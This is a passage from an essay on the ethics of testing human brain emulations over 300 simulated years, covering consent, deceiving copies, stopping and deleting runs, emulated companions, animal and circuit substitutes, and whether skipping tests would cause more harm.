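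Getting a volunteer's consent conflicts with deceiving the copy, because the copy would remember agreeing to the test. To keep the copy from knowing about the test, the operators would have to erase that memory, which would hide from the copy that it had ever had a choice, or scan the volunteer before explaining the test, in which case the copy would never have had one.

As a partial compromise, the volunteer could agree that a hundred copies will enter the test and one will enter service, and that nobody will tell any of them which it is. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo. But each copy could work out that it had a 99% chance of being in the test. The copy in service would reason the same way, and might treat real patients as actors. Bradley and Saad mention that developers could maintain this doubt on purpose, as a safeguard against misbehaviour.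 But keeping a copy in doubt for three centuries would be cruel, and a hospital shouldn't want a surgeon who is unsure whether her patients are real.

Telling the copy about the test would probably harm the results less than operators would fear. Knowing about the test doesn't stop a copy's memories from fading or prevent a seizure, so most of the slow faults would still appear. The operators would mainly lose evidence about conduct, such as whether the copy stays honest when it thinks nobody is watching. They could recover some of that evidence by announcing at the start that there will be staged emergencies, without giving the dates. A long deception might fail anyway, because the copy has 300 years to notice oddities in its world, and discovering the truth could ruin the rest of the run.

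### When should a run stop?

At a speed-up of 1,000, a copy lives through eleven months while its examiner sleeps for eight hours. A copy in agony can't wait that long, so the program has to stop the run automatically. IEET recommends putting a digital mind into a "sleep-mode" promptly if test equipment indicates a serious problem. A pause is the gentlest measure available, because the copy experiences nothing while it lasts and loses no memories if the run resumes.

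An automatic alarm would miss some suffering. Bradley and Saad note that an emulation may enter states outside the normal human range, which neuroscientists might not know how to interpret. They also think a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself. The emulation should therefore have its own stop signal that the operators can't overrule.

Stopping early also weakens the evidence. Suppose the operators end 30 of 100 runs at the first sign of severe depression, and the other 70 copies reach 300 in good health. If the operators ignore the 30, the upper limit on the risk of breakdown is about 4%. If they count all 30 as breakdowns, their best estimate is 30%. Some of the 30 would probably have recovered, but nobody will know how many.

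Treating the copies would be kinder and would make the test more useful. A working emulation would get help if it became depressed, so its employer needs to know how often copies break down despite treatment.

In the worst cases, nothing will help. Linssen and Koene consider an upload that is suffering and asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. They compare this to euthanasia. In a test, the copy could reasonably demand the deletion of every state saved since its run began. It has a weaker claim over the starting checkpoint, because the other copies share it and the emulation in service will start from it.

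### Is ending a run like death?

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg uses "partial deaths" to describe cases where an emulation is destroyed and replaced by a backup that lacks its recent memories. How bad such a death is plausibly depends on how much of the person the backup preserves.

| What the operators do | What the person loses | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run and resume it later | Nothing, though the outside world moves on | Dreamless sleep |
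| Delete a duplicate after a one-day examination | One day | Forgetting a day |
| Return a copy from age 300 to age 250 | 50 years | Severe amnesia |
| Delete a copy at 300 and keep only the starting checkpoint | Nearly everything since the scan | Close to death |
| Delete the copy and every backup | Everything | Death |

The fourth row describes the basic version of the test, in which operators discard the old copy and put the young one into service. If the volunteer was 40 at the scan and the copy has since lived for 300 years, the starting checkpoint holds less than an eighth of the copy's life. Telling the old copy that this younger self will live on is like telling a woman of 80 that her nine-year-old self will survive. Bradley and Saad accept that a person may survive some memory loss, but they regard deleting a copy outright as destroying a person, which usually wrongs that person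 seriously.

The operators could store the old copy instead of deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, once it is safe. But a state that nobody ever restarts is hardly better than a deleted one, and Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody destroys the backups. Promising to restart the copy on a fixed date, with money set aside to run it, would be more convincing than storage alone.

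### Duties to companions

If each subject has fifty emulated neighbours, a hundred runs contain about 1.5 million years of life instead of 30,000. The neighbours need the same chance as the subject to refuse and to leave, and the operators must not end a whole village because its subject has fallen ill.

Bostrom and Shulman would allow well-off digital actors, like human actors, to play characters who suffer. This could work for the patients in a staged epidemic. It works much less well for a husband of sixty years, because the actor would have to deceive his wife every day unless she knew he was acting. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that a digital actor who imagined a role too thoroughly might create a character inside its own mind that really suffered. They would accept programs that imitate suffering without feeling it, if such programs are possible, but those may be too shallow to play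 a spouse in a long marriage.

### Less harmful tests

*The Interests of Digital Minds* describes British rules for animal experiments that could serve as a model. Each project needs a licence, and researchers must replace animals with other methods where they can, use fewer animals, and refine procedures to reduce pain.

Yudkowsky's preference for checking neurons and small circuits instead of whole minds is a form of replacement. He was asking whether a copy is accurate, but the same approach would catch some faults that appear with age. A small circuit can run for 300 simulated years without containing a person.

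| Question | Substitute for a human mind | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does rounding freeze slow processes? | A few neurons | Very little |
| Does learning stay stable? | A small circuit | Effects of feedback between distant regions |
| How quickly do memories fade? | Circuits of increasing size | How people rehearse and use their memories |
| Does a whole brain wear out? | An emulated mouse | Whether a human brain fails in the same way |
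| Do a person's values change? | None | The whole question |

Small circuits can pass while the whole brain goes wrong, so good results would justify starting a run of a whole mind, but that run would still be needed. Testing larger pieces of brain raises the moral problem again. Niikawa and Sawai discuss human brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. There is no widely accepted way to tell whether organoids are conscious, so some ethicists want researchers to treat them as if they were. By the same reasoning, operators should be careful with an emulated cortex long before it amounts to a person.

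The next tests could use animals, and Sandberg would begin with snails and flies before moving on to mice, according to Inverse. Three hundred years is nearly four human lifetimes. Four mouse lifetimes last only about eight years, which an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time would cover in three days. But scanning kills the original animals, and the emulated ones may suffer too. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," Sandberg has said. He has also suggested virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo. Because pain is part of how animals learn, painkillers would work better in a test of memory or numerical errors than in a test of how an animal copes with injury.

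When human runs begin, the operators can reduce the number of lives they put at risk by testing in small groups. If the true risk of breakdown is 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten copies will break down and reveal the fault, so the other ninety in a planned run of 100 would usually never have to experience it. Each group adds 110 days to the project, which is a small delay for the harm it could prevent.

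Subjects could also go on living after the test. A copy that came out after 300 years would find the outside world less than four months older and its old friends still alive, though it might no longer remember them. Letting subjects live on would remove the worst feature of the basic test, which is that success ends in deletion. But it wouldn't excuse harm done during the run. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's remark that nobody can justify punching a colleague on the nose by pointing to a pay rise they once helped her get. A good life for one copy after the test also wouldn't make up for another copy's breakdown.

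### Would it be worse not to test?

If nobody runs the test, the first people to upload would discover the same faults themselves at ordinary speed, perhaps with nobody watching and with no biological life to return to. Suppose again that the risk of breakdown over 300 years is 20%. A million untested uploads would suffer about 200,000 breakdowns, compared with about 20 in a hundred test runs, or two in a first group of ten. If only fifty people ever uploaded, there would be about ten breakdowns without a test, so a hundred runs would do more harm than they could prevent. The case for testing therefore depends on how many people would otherwise upload, and on whether the operators would act on a bad result.

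The totals don't show who bears the harm, which matters because the copies that suffer in the test are not the people it protects. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of arguments for harming some people for the greater good, since such arguments have been used to excuse many atrocities. They also criticise the argument that a less careful rival will get there first, because each company that accepts it speeds up the race. A third option is to neither test nor commit. If a dying patient wants to be scanned, the clinic can store the scan and not run it until tests on small circuits and animals have provided better evidence.

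Testing deceived copies and then deleting them would be very hard to defend if the emulation is good enough to be worth testing. A small group of volunteers who know where they are, can leave at any time and go on living afterwards would be more like the first patients to have a new operation. Ten runs without problems might satisfy someone who is about to die, but healthy people would have to wait until many more volunteers had been through the test. Nobody would be entitled to reach that number by making unlimited copies of the few people willing to take part.
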